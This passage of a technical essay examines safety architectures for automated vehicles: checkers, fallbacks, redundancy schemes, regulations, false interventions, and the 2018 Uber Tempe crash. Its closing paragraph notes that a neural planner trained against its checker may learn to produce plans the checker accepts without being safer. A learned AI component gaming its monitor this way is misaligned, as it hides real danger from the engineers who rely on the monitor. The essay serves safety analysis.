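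Restrictions also work only for hazards tied to a place, a time or the weather. An operator could give up considerable business to keep its cars off school bus routes on school mornings, but the cars might still meet buses that are running late or taking field trips. A restriction that prevented the Cruise accident would have to exclude any street with pedestrians, which would leave a robotaxi almost nowhere to drive.

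### Whether collisions make up most of the severe risk

Supporters of a simple envelope can reply that few people die because a car drove through police tape. Most road deaths come from collisions, so a checker that prevents collisions removes most of the severe risk, and developers can deal with the rest by ordinary testing.

The incident data give this some support. The Los Angeles Times cites Waymo's own figures, covering 170 million driverless miles, which show its cars to be 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports about two dozen school-bus incidents in Austin by January 2026. Waymo's safety chief pointed out that none had involved a collision and said he was confident that the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers. Other vehicles also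 passed the bus on 12 January, which is consistent with his claim, but a single morning is weak evidence.

Waymo's mileage figures cover the whole car, including its learned components, so they don't show how much a checker would contribute. Two dozen illegal passes without a collision are also weak evidence that such passes are safe. If each had a one-in-ten chance of hitting a child, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of the 24 did.

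The data may also undercount the hazards that the envelope misses. When a Waymo robotaxi struck a child near a school in California in January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company reported it to the regulator itself (NHTSA, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). But the first school-bus investigation began with a media report (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). The Austin buses had cameras to record cars that passed them illegally. Most streets have no such cameras, so a car that ignores a police officer or drives over a fire hose may leave no record unless someone complains.

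Collision statistics also include crashes caused by hazards that the envelope doesn't cover. If a robotaxi passed a stopped bus and hit a child who ran out, the crash would count as a pedestrian collision, although the cause would be the car's failure to stop for the bus. Cruise described the San Francisco crash as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles and the most severe accident in its history. It counts as one collision in the statistics, but the car made the injuries worse by moving off afterwards, which a distance rule would have allowed.

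Even if the defence is right about the proportions, it doesn't justify a QM planner. Suppose 95% of a planner's severe risk comes from hazards that the envelope covers, and the checker prevents 99.9% of that. The severe risk falls by a factor of about 20. Making the checker perfect on those hazards would hardly reduce the risk further, because about 98% of what remains comes from hazards that the envelope doesn't cover. The checker is well worth having, but any large further improvement has to come from the planner or from new rules.

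## The fallback when no driver can take over

After a checker correctly rejects a plan, something else must control the vehicle. In the X-62A aircraft a safety pilot takes over, and in a car with ordinary lane keeping the driver does. A car that drives itself on the motorway without an attentive driver has only its fallback, which so far has been a simple braking manoeuvre.

### Fail-silent and fail-operational design

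A fail-silent system, such as a lane-keeping assistant, switches itself off when it detects its own fault. When the assistant stops steering, it sounds a warning, and the driver, who should already be watching the road, keeps the car in its lane. Engineers therefore need reliable fault detection but not a second system that can steer.

A fail-operational system continues to work safely after one of its parts has failed, as explained in *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* by TTTech Auto, which sells safety technology to carmakers. Ghadhab, Junges and colleagues (2019) require this only for a limited time, such as 10 seconds, in *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees*, a study from BMW and RWTH Aachen University.

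How long the car has to keep going depends on who takes over. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 lane keeping, normally gives the driver 10 seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself. A Level 4 car must be able to stop without any response from a driver. Engineers call this stop the minimal risk manoeuvre, and the state it ends in the minimal risk condition.

Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* that simply stopping after a critical error could be very risky in the left lane of a motorway or in a tunnel. They conclude that the car still needs at least a reduced ability to drive itself.

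### What the fallback has to do

If the planner's computer crashes while the motorway car is in the middle of three lanes at 30 m/s, the simple fallback stops the car in 5.5 seconds and 90 metres. On a gentle bend with a radius of 1 kilometre, a car that braked in a straight line would end up 4 metres to one side, in the next lane. Even the simplest stop therefore needs working steering and knowledge of where the lane goes.

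Reaching the hard shoulder takes much longer. If the car needs 5 seconds to find a gap, 4 seconds for each of two lane changes and 10 seconds to brake at 3 m/s², it takes 23 seconds and travels 540 metres to stop. Throughout, the fallback has to detect vehicles approaching from behind, check that there is a shoulder and that it is empty, and steer and brake.

The checker could approve the whole manoeuvre in advance and store it, as Black-Box Simplex does. That works for short stops but not for this one. If a neighbouring car may accelerate or brake at up to 3 m/s², its position is uncertain by 1.5 metres either way after one second, 24 metres after four and 150 metres after ten. So no checker could guarantee, before the manoeuvre starts, that there will be a gap for the second lane change.

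*Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) uses three fallbacks in order. The car first continues its last planned trajectory, which is enough for a brief failure. If that trajectory is no longer safe, the car follows a separate fail-safe trajectory, and if the assumptions behind that one no longer hold, it makes an emergency stop. The emergency stop isn't verified, because there is no further fallback to replace it. The design avoided collisions in handcrafted simulator scenarios, even when the researchers gave it unsafe commands.

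Engineers can also design the doer to always keep a fallback available. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), the controller computes two plans at once, a normal one and one that reaches a safe "recovery set" within a fixed number of steps. The second plan relies only on a separate fallback measurement, so it remains available when the main perception becomes unreliable. For the motorway car, this could mean staying out of the fast lane when dense traffic would prevent it from moving back. But the planner is QM, so an ASIL D checker would have to confirm that the second plan exists.

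The fallback now has to handle perception, prediction, planning and control, as the planner does. Each task is easier for the fallback because it never has to overtake, find an exit or keep the ride comfortable. But it has to do them all to ASIL D, so using a neural network to find the hard shoulder would bring back the problem of getting a network rated to that level.

Törngren and colleagues try to keep the fallback simple enough to assure. It uses a simplified model of the surroundings, algorithms based on physical models, and its own highly reliable sensors, which could be developed from those in today's emergency braking systems. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) similarly backs up learned perception with simpler, non-AI algorithms. Conventional algorithms can plausibly detect solid obstacles, as Bansal and colleagues showed with their lidar detector. But without learning, it is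 much harder to find a lane edge where the paint is worn or to tell a hard shoulder from a slip road.

I think the most promising way to limit the problem is to restrict where the car drives. A car in the inside lane at 60 km/h, beside a continuous hard shoulder, needs only one lane change to reach the shoulder and only has to see a short distance behind it, so its fallback could be a fairly simple program. For a car in the middle lane at 108 km/h, the fallback is close to a second self-driving system.

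### Who decides when the channels disagree

According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safetronic 2024*, an industry working group found that the most suitable architectures for highly automated driving combine a doer, a checker and a fallback. The published designs differ in how much the fallback can do and in which component settles a disagreement.

The simplest design is the D(D) + QM(D) split with a simple stop, in which the car brakes whenever the checker rejects the planner's output. If the checker fails, a timer in the brake controller has to stop the car. After any serious failure, the car stops in its lane, and the steering may no longer follow the road.

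A safety supervisor can also drive the vehicle. In one of the concepts that Ghadhab and colleagues analyse, a QM nominal path plans the full journey, including comfort. An ASIL D safety path runs continuously alongside it, with reduced perception and planning, and calculates a range of safe trajectories. The safety path takes over if the nominal trajectory lies outside that range. The concepts are illustrative and don't describe BMW's actual products.

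Törngren and colleagues are more careful about when the supervisor should take over. Their supervisor monitors the traffic and the health of the nominal channel, including its error reports and whether the car follows the trajectory the channel announced. If another driver does something dangerous, the nominal channel should respond first, and the supervisor steps in only if it doesn't. This keeps the two channels from evading the same car in different directions. Törngren and colleagues leave open whether the supervisor can also make up for the nominal channel's perception errors, since simpler and more cautious perception may raise false alarms.

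They also propose an inexpensive way to handle a broken supervisor. The supervisor sends the nominal channel a regular "live signal", and when the signal stops, the nominal channel brings the car to a safe stop. During that stop, the car relies on the unrated planner alone. Suppose the supervisor fails once in 100,000 hours, the planner produces a dangerous plan once in 100 hours, and the stop takes 23 seconds. If the failures are independent, the rate of unchecked dangerous plans is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, well below 10⁻⁸. That rate is acceptable, but the planner now has a safety task, which a QM rating doesn't cover.

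Voting treats the channels as equals. In another of Ghadhab and colleagues' concepts, three paths each meet ASIL B and an ASIL D voter rejects any single path that is wrong. Each path still has to be good enough for its rating, as BMW's traffic-jam example showed. Voting also works only when the channels' answers can match. Three channels can vote on whether to brake, but if one plans to pass a lorry on the left, one on the right and one to stay in the lane, there is no majority, and averaging the left and right routes would steer the car into the lorry.

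Mobileye designed its Primary-Guardian-Fallback arrangement for decisions with more than two options, such as which trajectory to follow. The Primary proposes a trajectory, and the Guardian checks whether it is valid. If it is, the car follows it. Otherwise the car follows the Fallback, which is itself a complete self-driving system. For a yes-or-no decision, the result is the same as a majority vote. If the camera is the Primary, the radar the Guardian and the lidar the Fallback, the lidar's answer is used only when the other two disagree, and it must match one of them.

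Mobileye's chief executive and chief technology officer, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state that if each system fails with probability at most ε and the failures are independent, the combination fails with a probability of order ε². The reason is that one error is never enough. The car follows a bad path only if the Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it, or if the Guardian rejects the Primary and the Fallback is wrong. Adding up the cases gives

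3ε² − 2ε³,

the same as for a two-out-of-three vote. If each system errs once in 1,000 decisions, the combination errs about three times in a million.

This result depends on the subsystems failing independently. If 1% of the Primary's errors also occur in the Guardian, the combined rate rises from 3 to 13 in a million. To make failures more independent, Mobileye divides its perception into a camera subsystem and a radar and lidar subsystem, and claims that their probabilities of missing an object can then be multiplied, though heavy spray could still degrade both.

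Using a full driving system as the Fallback also makes the Guardian's mistakes less serious. If the Guardian wrongly rejects a good plan, the car follows another plan that is usually good as well, whereas a checker with a simple stop would make the car brake on the motorway.

Mobileye's argument is based on failure rates, which don't determine the ASILs. If the Primary were QM(D), the Guardian and the Fallback would have to be D(D), and one of those is a complete self-driving system. B(D) + B(D) doesn't fit either, because the argument assumes that every system sometimes fails. The arrangement therefore needs the standard to give numerical credit for imperfect channels, as Werling and colleagues want it to.

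| Arrangement | Ratings for an ASIL D goal | When the channels disagree | If the checking element fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doer, checker and simple stop | Planner QM(D), the rest D(D) | The car brakes | A timer makes the brakes stop the car |
| Nominal channel and supervisor | Nominal channel QM, supervisor D | The supervisor drives to a stop | The nominal channel stops the car unchecked |
| Three voting paths | Each path B, voter D | The majority wins, if there is one | A wrong voter can select a wrong path |
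| Primary, Guardian and Fallback | Depends on credit for imperfect channels | The Guardian chooses between the other two | The car follows the Primary or the Fallback, either of which should be sound |

All of these designs need something to carry out the final choice, and it must not be a single point of failure. TTTech Auto describes an architecture by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz in which the primary, the monitor and the fallback may each fail in any way. A separate decision system, made up of two units with built-in fault detection, selects the output, and the brakes and steering use a simple protocol to pick one output in each cycle. The company reports that it explored all the failure scenarios of this architecture by computer and found it safe. The search covers which unit fails and what the others then do, but not whether any unit can recognise a hazard such as a stopped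 lorry.

### When the planner's availability becomes a safety requirement

The D(D) + QM(D) split relies on the fallback being safe whenever the planner fails. Usually, though, each use of the fallback carries some risk, and the fallback can drive safely only for a limited time. If the planner fails too often, the risk from the fallback alone can violate the safety goal, even if the checker catches every bad plan. The planner therefore still has to work reliably.

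The first limit is on how many times the fallback can be used. Sometimes this limit is physical, as when a backup brake supply holds enough pressure for only three stops. More often, it exists because every use exposes the car to some danger. The table uses an assumed limit of 10⁻⁸ harmful events per hour from the fallback, borrowed from the ASIL D hardware target. Its figures for the risk per use are invented.

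| Where the fallback stops the car | Chance of severe harm per use | Planner may give up at most | Failure-free test driving needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a fast lane | 1 in 1,000 | Once in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours |
| On the hard shoulder | 1 in 100,000 | Once in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours |
| In a car park off the motorway | 1 in 10 million | Once in 10 hours | 30 hours |

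The system switches to the fallback whenever the planner's computer crashes, its plan arrives late or the checker rejects the plan. Needless rejections add risk too, because the fallback is just as dangerous when nothing was wrong with the plan.

The fallback can also drive only for a limited time, because it usually has no backup of its own and a second fault could leave the car out of control. ISO 26262 calls the longest acceptable period the "emergency operation tolerant time interval", and the part of the standard that explains its key concepts has a clause on it (ISO, 2018). Ghadhab and colleagues calculate how limiting the time in a degraded state affects the risk for the whole system.

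Suppose the planner hands control to the fallback once in 100 hours and the fallback's hardware fails once in 100,000 hours. If the car then drives on for an hour, the fallback fails while in control 10⁻⁷ times per hour of normal driving, ten times the target of 10⁻⁸. If the car stops within 23 seconds, the rate falls to 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a long tunnel, the car may not reach a safe place in time, so the planner must hand over very rarely there.

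A better fallback can lower the rating that hazard analysis gives a planner failure. If the planner fails and the car stops in a fast lane, the hazard could have severity S3, exposure E4 and controllability C2, since drivers behind can normally avoid a stationary car. That makes it ASIL C. If the fallback nearly always reaches the shoulder, only tunnels and roadworks remain dangerous, so the exposure may fall to E2 and the rating to ASIL A, which is still above QM.

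A second planner could take over when the first can't continue. *The Safety Shell* (2023) proposes several driving channels and an arbiter that chooses among them, because existing safeguards gain safety only by interrupting the journey too often. In numerical case studies, its design was at least as safe as the alternatives and kept the car driving itself more of the time. But two QM planners can't formally share the availability requirement, because every permitted ASIL split leaves at least one side with an ASIL rating.

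The availability requirement is still much easier to meet than the one the checker took over. A network may produce bad plans as long as it does so rarely enough, and 100 test cars driving 10 hours a day would complete the 300,000 hours in the top row in 300 days. But ISO 26262 doesn't accept driving hours in place of rigorous development, so even a planner that passed this test would have no ASIL.

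### What UN and national rules require

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, require manufacturers to show in a safety case that their system poses no unreasonable risk, to run a safety management system, and to monitor the cars in service.

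According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, the drafters replaced the term "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one of the tables with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term fits better because a car stopped on a motorway has reduced its risk but not necessarily minimised it. Another amendment, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), gives a deceleration of 4 m/s² for this fallback. At that rate, a car travelling at 30 m/s would need 7.5 seconds and about 113 metres to stop once the brakes act. Regulation No. 157 uses the same figure for the minimal-risk manoeuvre of a Level 3 car and treats emergency braking to avoid a crash separately.

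The rules don't prescribe an architecture. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one amendment includes a question about how the system responds to failures and lists fallback operation, redundancy, diverse systems and removal of driving functions as possible answers. A manufacturer could therefore propose any of the arrangements above.

National law can be more specific about the stopping place. Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved areas, defines the minimal risk condition as a stop in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. A fallback that just brakes in its lane would meet this definition only if the car could not reach a safer place.

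The UN rules may not require manufacturers to report how dangerous completed fallback stops are, which is the most useful figure because it determines how reliable the planner has to be. In April 2026, SAE International pointed out that manufacturers must report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place, which the draft didn't define. Manufacturers didn't have to report conflicts with other traffic during the manoeuvre either, according to the proposal that GlobalAutoRegs lists. The June version changed the fallback requirements again, so the gap may have narrowed. If it hasn't, regulators will learn only how often fallbacks fail to stop cars.

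## False interventions and what they cost

Some of the plans that the motorway car's checker rejects will have been safe, so some of the car's fallback stops will be needless.

### Two errors and one threshold

A checker can miss a dangerous plan, or it can override a doer that was behaving safely. With the same sensors and software, making one error rarer usually makes the other more common.

Suppose the radar's measurements of the gap scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The checker should reject a true gap of 41 metres and accept one of 45.

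| Checker brakes below | Misses a true gap of 41 m | Brakes at a true gap of 45 m |
|---|---|---|
| 42 m | 1 time in 6 | 1 time in 740 |
| 43 m | 1 time in 44 | 1 time in 44 |
| 44 m | 1 time in 740 | 1 time in 6 |

Only better information lowers both error rates. If the standard deviation were half a metre and the threshold were 43 metres, each error would occur about once in 32,000 measurements.

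### Hundreds of false interventions for each real one

Suppose the checker decides ten times a second and has a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly rejecting a safe plan each time. It makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so it intervenes falsely about once in 28 hours. If the planner produces a dangerous plan once in 10,000 hours, there are about 360 false interventions for each real one. The two would be equally common only if the chance of a wrong rejection fell to about one in 360 million per decision.

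This calculation assumes that the decisions are independent. In practice, false alarms cluster, because whatever confuses the radar in one cycle is usually still there in the next. If each false alarm lasted five cycles, the same error rate would produce 72 separate interventions for each real one. False alarms can also cluster by location, so every car in a fleet may brake at the same sign gantry.

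Waiting for a second alarm before braking could easily cause more interventions than it prevents. If errors were independent, it would reduce false interventions to one in 28 million hours, but a gantry that causes the first alarm will probably cause the second too. The envelope also has to allow for the time spent waiting. One extra second would raise the RSS distance at 30 m/s from 42 metres to 91, so the checker would reject many more plans.

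### What a needless stop costs

The most direct danger is a rear-end collision. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević point out in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation* that a driver behind may not expect sudden braking in ordinary traffic. Suppose the motorway car brakes at 6 m/s² for no reason, and the driver behind is 30 metres back and takes 1.5 seconds to react. Even if that driver brakes just as hard, the second car hits the first after about four seconds, travelling 32 km/h faster.

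If one in 1,000 needless stops in a fast lane causes severe harm, as in the earlier fallback example, the checker above causes 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ severe accidents per hour, which is 3,600 times the ASIL D hardware target. Even if every dangerous plan would otherwise have caused a severe accident, the checker would cause about one severe accident for every three it prevented.

False interventions also make the car less useful. A driverless taxi that worked ten hours a day would stop needlessly about every three days. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would make 3,600 needless stops daily and ten necessary ones. Each stop could block a lane until the car or a remote operator cleared it.

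It is hard to tell from accident records how much harm needless braking does. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber from behind. Unpredictable braking could explain this pattern, but rear-end crashes are common among human drivers too, and the totals don't separate needless braking from other causes.

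All these costs put pressure on developers to make the checker less sensitive, delay it or switch it off.

### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's final report explains how concern about false alarms had affected the car's braking.

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It determined that she was fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 22 metres away and travelling at 70 km/h.

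Uber defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. When the software detected one, it suppressed braking for one second, during which it could verify the hazard and calculate another path, or the human operator could take over. Uber told the investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

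After the delay, the car braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within those limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. If the obstacle stayed in the way, the delay made a collision unavoidable in nearly every true emergency. A car travelling at 70 km/h needs 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s², and it travels 19 metres during the delay before it starts braking.

In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator's phone had been streaming a television show, and she looked back at the road only about a second before the crash. The car hit Herzberg at 63 km/h.

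Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. With the jerk limit of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², so the car would probably still have hit her at more than 50 km/h. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been under 40 km/h. These are rough estimates that ignore the extra time earlier braking would have given her to walk clear.

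Uber's emergency logic relied on the same perception that had failed, so it wasn't an independent checker. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was closer to one, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. Fortune (2018) quoted Uber's explanation from the preliminary investigation that this was to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior". According to the final report, it was disabled because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

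Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three, although the simulation assumed ideal sensors.

Uber may also have been under commercial pressure. Streetsblog California's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) cites a press report in which two anonymous Uber sources said the company had "tuned" its emergency braking to react less to unidentified objects. It also cites another report that Uber was rushing to offer paid rides by the end of the year. The NTSB's account of the one-second delay doesn't depend on these reports.

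After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. It also let the car brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe, and kept Volvo's system active after resolving the radar and brake conflicts. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 40 km/h. At that speed the car can stop in about 9 metres and doesn't need to react to anything far away, so the result is weak evidence of how often it would have braked needlessly at 70 km/h.

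### Tests for needless braking

The US rule for automatic emergency braking limits needless braking. The current text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, applies to most cars and light trucks built from 1 September 2029. In the false-activation tests, the system must not add 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more to the braking that the driver's pedal use alone would produce.

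In one test, the vehicle approaches a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, 2.4 by 3.7 metres and 25 millimetres thick. In the other, it passes two stationary vehicles outside its path, according to 4activeSystems' *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*. The Department of Transportation listed both tests and possible alternatives in its 2023 proposal.

These tests cover two known causes of false alarms under favourable conditions. The rule excludes rain, fog, overhead signs, bridges and gantries from testing, although radar can mistake a gantry for an obstacle. A few runs also can't establish how often a system brakes needlessly in traffic. A manufacturer would need about 30,000 hours of driving without any needless braking to show with 95% confidence that it happens less than once in 10,000 hours.

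Drivers may be tempted to switch the system off, so the rule also generally bars manufacturers from providing a control that disables it. The system must return to its default mode each time the driver starts the vehicle. One exception allows deactivation when another vehicle system would impair emergency braking. That wording might be broad enough to cover a conflict like the one between Uber's radars and Volvo's.

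### Why checkers intervene too early

Some false interventions come from measurement errors, such as a radar reflection that looks like a lorry. Others happen when the checker measures everything correctly but enforces a cautious rule. If the checker rejects the motorway car's plan to follow at 40 metres and the car in front never brakes hard, the plan would have been harmless.

Much of this caution comes from worst-case assumptions. The RSS distance rises from 42 to 83 metres if engineers can guarantee only gentle braking. The brakes and road usually allow harder braking, but the checker cannot detect this. Auto GCAS avoids most of this problem because it acts only after a healthy pilot would normally have pulled up.

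Allowing for sensor error increases the required gap from 42 metres to about 49 if the measured gap may be 2 metres too long and each car's speed may be wrong by 0.5 m/s. The calculation assumes that all three errors are at their worst at once, which rarely happens.

The envelope may also be smaller than necessary. As Jäger and colleagues explain, engineers often use a simple shape, such as an ellipsoid, to approximate the region from which the fallback can recover. The shape has to fit inside the true region, so the checker intervenes unnecessarily in the part of the region outside the shape. If one shape has to be valid at every speed and on every bend, the worst combination of speed and bend determines its size.

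Checkers that predict future states have a related problem, called the wrapping effect. To keep the calculation manageable, the software encloses the possible states in a simple shape at each step, which adds unreachable states that it then carries into the next step. For example, if a square set of states turns by 45 degrees at each step and the software encloses it in an upright square, the enclosed area doubles each time. After ten steps, the area is 1,024 times too large, and the checker may predict a collision that can't happen.

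### Making interventions rarer or milder

Jäger and colleagues calculate separate recovery regions for different operating conditions before the system runs, so the checker can use the one that fits the current conditions. They also provide several fallback controllers, since one may recover from a state where another can't. However, the checker must then identify the conditions correctly and switch safely between fallbacks, so more of the system has to be developed to the full integrity rating.

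Better measurements shrink the sensor margins, as the half-metre radar in the threshold example did. The improved sensors and the software that combines their data must also meet ASIL D, or the smaller margins are not justified.

A graded response makes false interventions less harmful. If the motorway car first brakes at 2 m/s² instead of 6, the driver following 30 metres behind is closing in at only 3 m/s after reacting, and has more than nine seconds to brake slightly harder. The car can brake this gently only if the checker intervenes earlier, while there is still room for full braking later.

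Graded responses still add time. Bansal and colleagues' lane-aware checker could release the accelerator instead of braking, yet the runs that finished with it took 15.1 seconds on average, compared with 10.5 for the unprotected network. The unprotected network was faster partly because it drove at speeds from which the checker could not guarantee a stop.

Blending the doer's and fallback's commands is gentler than switching between them. But Jäger and colleagues note that engineers may have to let the fallback act before it is necessary so that they can prove the blend is safe. Interventions then become more frequent. Guardrails also acted early near its altitude floor.

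The remaining remedy is to have the doer plan inside the envelope, so that the checker has less to reject.

### A proof of no false interventions

Mehmed and colleagues apply this remedy to a commander-monitor design, another name for doer and checker. In their basic design, each side uses its own sensor data to calculate the free space, where the car can drive with a sufficiently low risk of collision. The monitor accepts a trajectory only if it lies entirely within the monitor's own free space. Because the monitor is simpler and less precise, it may draw a wider boundary around another car and reject a safe trajectory.

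In the improved design, the monitor sends its free space to the commander, which plans only within the area that both mark as free. If the monitor wrongly marks an occupied area as free, a healthy commander still avoids it. If the monitor wrongly marks a free area as occupied, the car may take a different route or have no valid trajectory.

They modelled this design in SAL, a model checker that searches for violations of a stated property, and proved the property by k-induction. Ordinary induction shows that a property holds at the start and that each step preserves it. K-induction checks the first k steps, then shows that whenever the property has held for k steps in a row, it also holds in the next. This can make a proof possible when one step doesn't contain enough information.

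A proof shows that if the commander works correctly, the system either outputs the same trajectory as an ideal driving system or has a faulty monitor, in which case it outputs no trajectory or another one that passes the check. A working monitor therefore never rejects the trajectory of a working commander. An expert built the model and the proof in less than a month, and the tool verified the proof in seconds.

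The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Only one part fails at a time. The commander, the monitor's perception and the final check fail independently.
- If the final check fails, it outputs nothing, and a backup system takes over.
- The two sides exchange data on time, so they compare the same moment.
- Whenever both sides are healthy, there is a trajectory that fits both free spaces.

The result depends mostly on the last assumption. The model treats free spaces and trajectories as abstract objects without shapes or distances, so it can't be used to show that a gap between two lorries is wide enough for both sides. If the monitor's margins close the gap, the real car may find no valid trajectory even though neither side has failed. Mehmed and colleagues also acknowledge that fitting both free spaces may make the ride less comfortable. The car takes a detour or drives more slowly in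 cases where the monitor would previously have rejected a safe trajectory.

The proof assumes that a correct commander always stays within the combined space. A neural planner that receives this space as an input may usually stay inside it, but is not guaranteed to. Developers could add conventional software that adjusts the planner's trajectory to fit, and false interventions would then depend on how well that software worked.

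The proof doesn't cover misses, which Mehmed and colleagues leave to design diversity, ASIL decomposition and certification.

### Do frequent interventions count against the doer?

Koopman and Wagner place all the safety requirements on the monitor, which suggests that interventions don't count as safety failures, because an intervention means the design is working. A QM planner also has no formal limit on how often it may need correcting.

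If the checker misses a fixed share of dangerous plans, a planner that produces ten times as many of them makes the car ten times as dangerous. Frequent interventions may also mean that the planner often drives in conditions where the checker is weak, such as heavy spray.

The total number of interventions is a poor measure of how often the planner creates real danger. In the earlier example, the checker intervenes 361 times in 10,000 hours, once for a real danger. If a new version of the planner created real dangers ten times as often, the total would rise to 370. That 2.5% increase is well within ordinary random variation, so developers watching only the total would probably not notice that the planner had become worse.

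They have to sort the interventions instead. Uber's operators did this by hand when they took over from the software, tapping "Critical" for a potentially hazardous situation and "Autonomy" for a non-hazardous one. A fleet with 3,600 false interventions a day would need automatic sorting, for example by simulating the outcome of the rejected plan. Terrosi and colleagues could replay their simulated crashes exactly, but after a real intervention nobody knows what the other drivers would have done. Many cases would remain ambiguous, such as the car that followed 40 metres behind a driver who never braked.

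A low count is just as hard to interpret. The planner may drive well, the checker may miss the planner's mistakes, or training against the checker may have taught the planner to produce plans the checker accepts. To tell these apart, developers need to examine a sample of the plans the checker approved as well as the ones it rejected.
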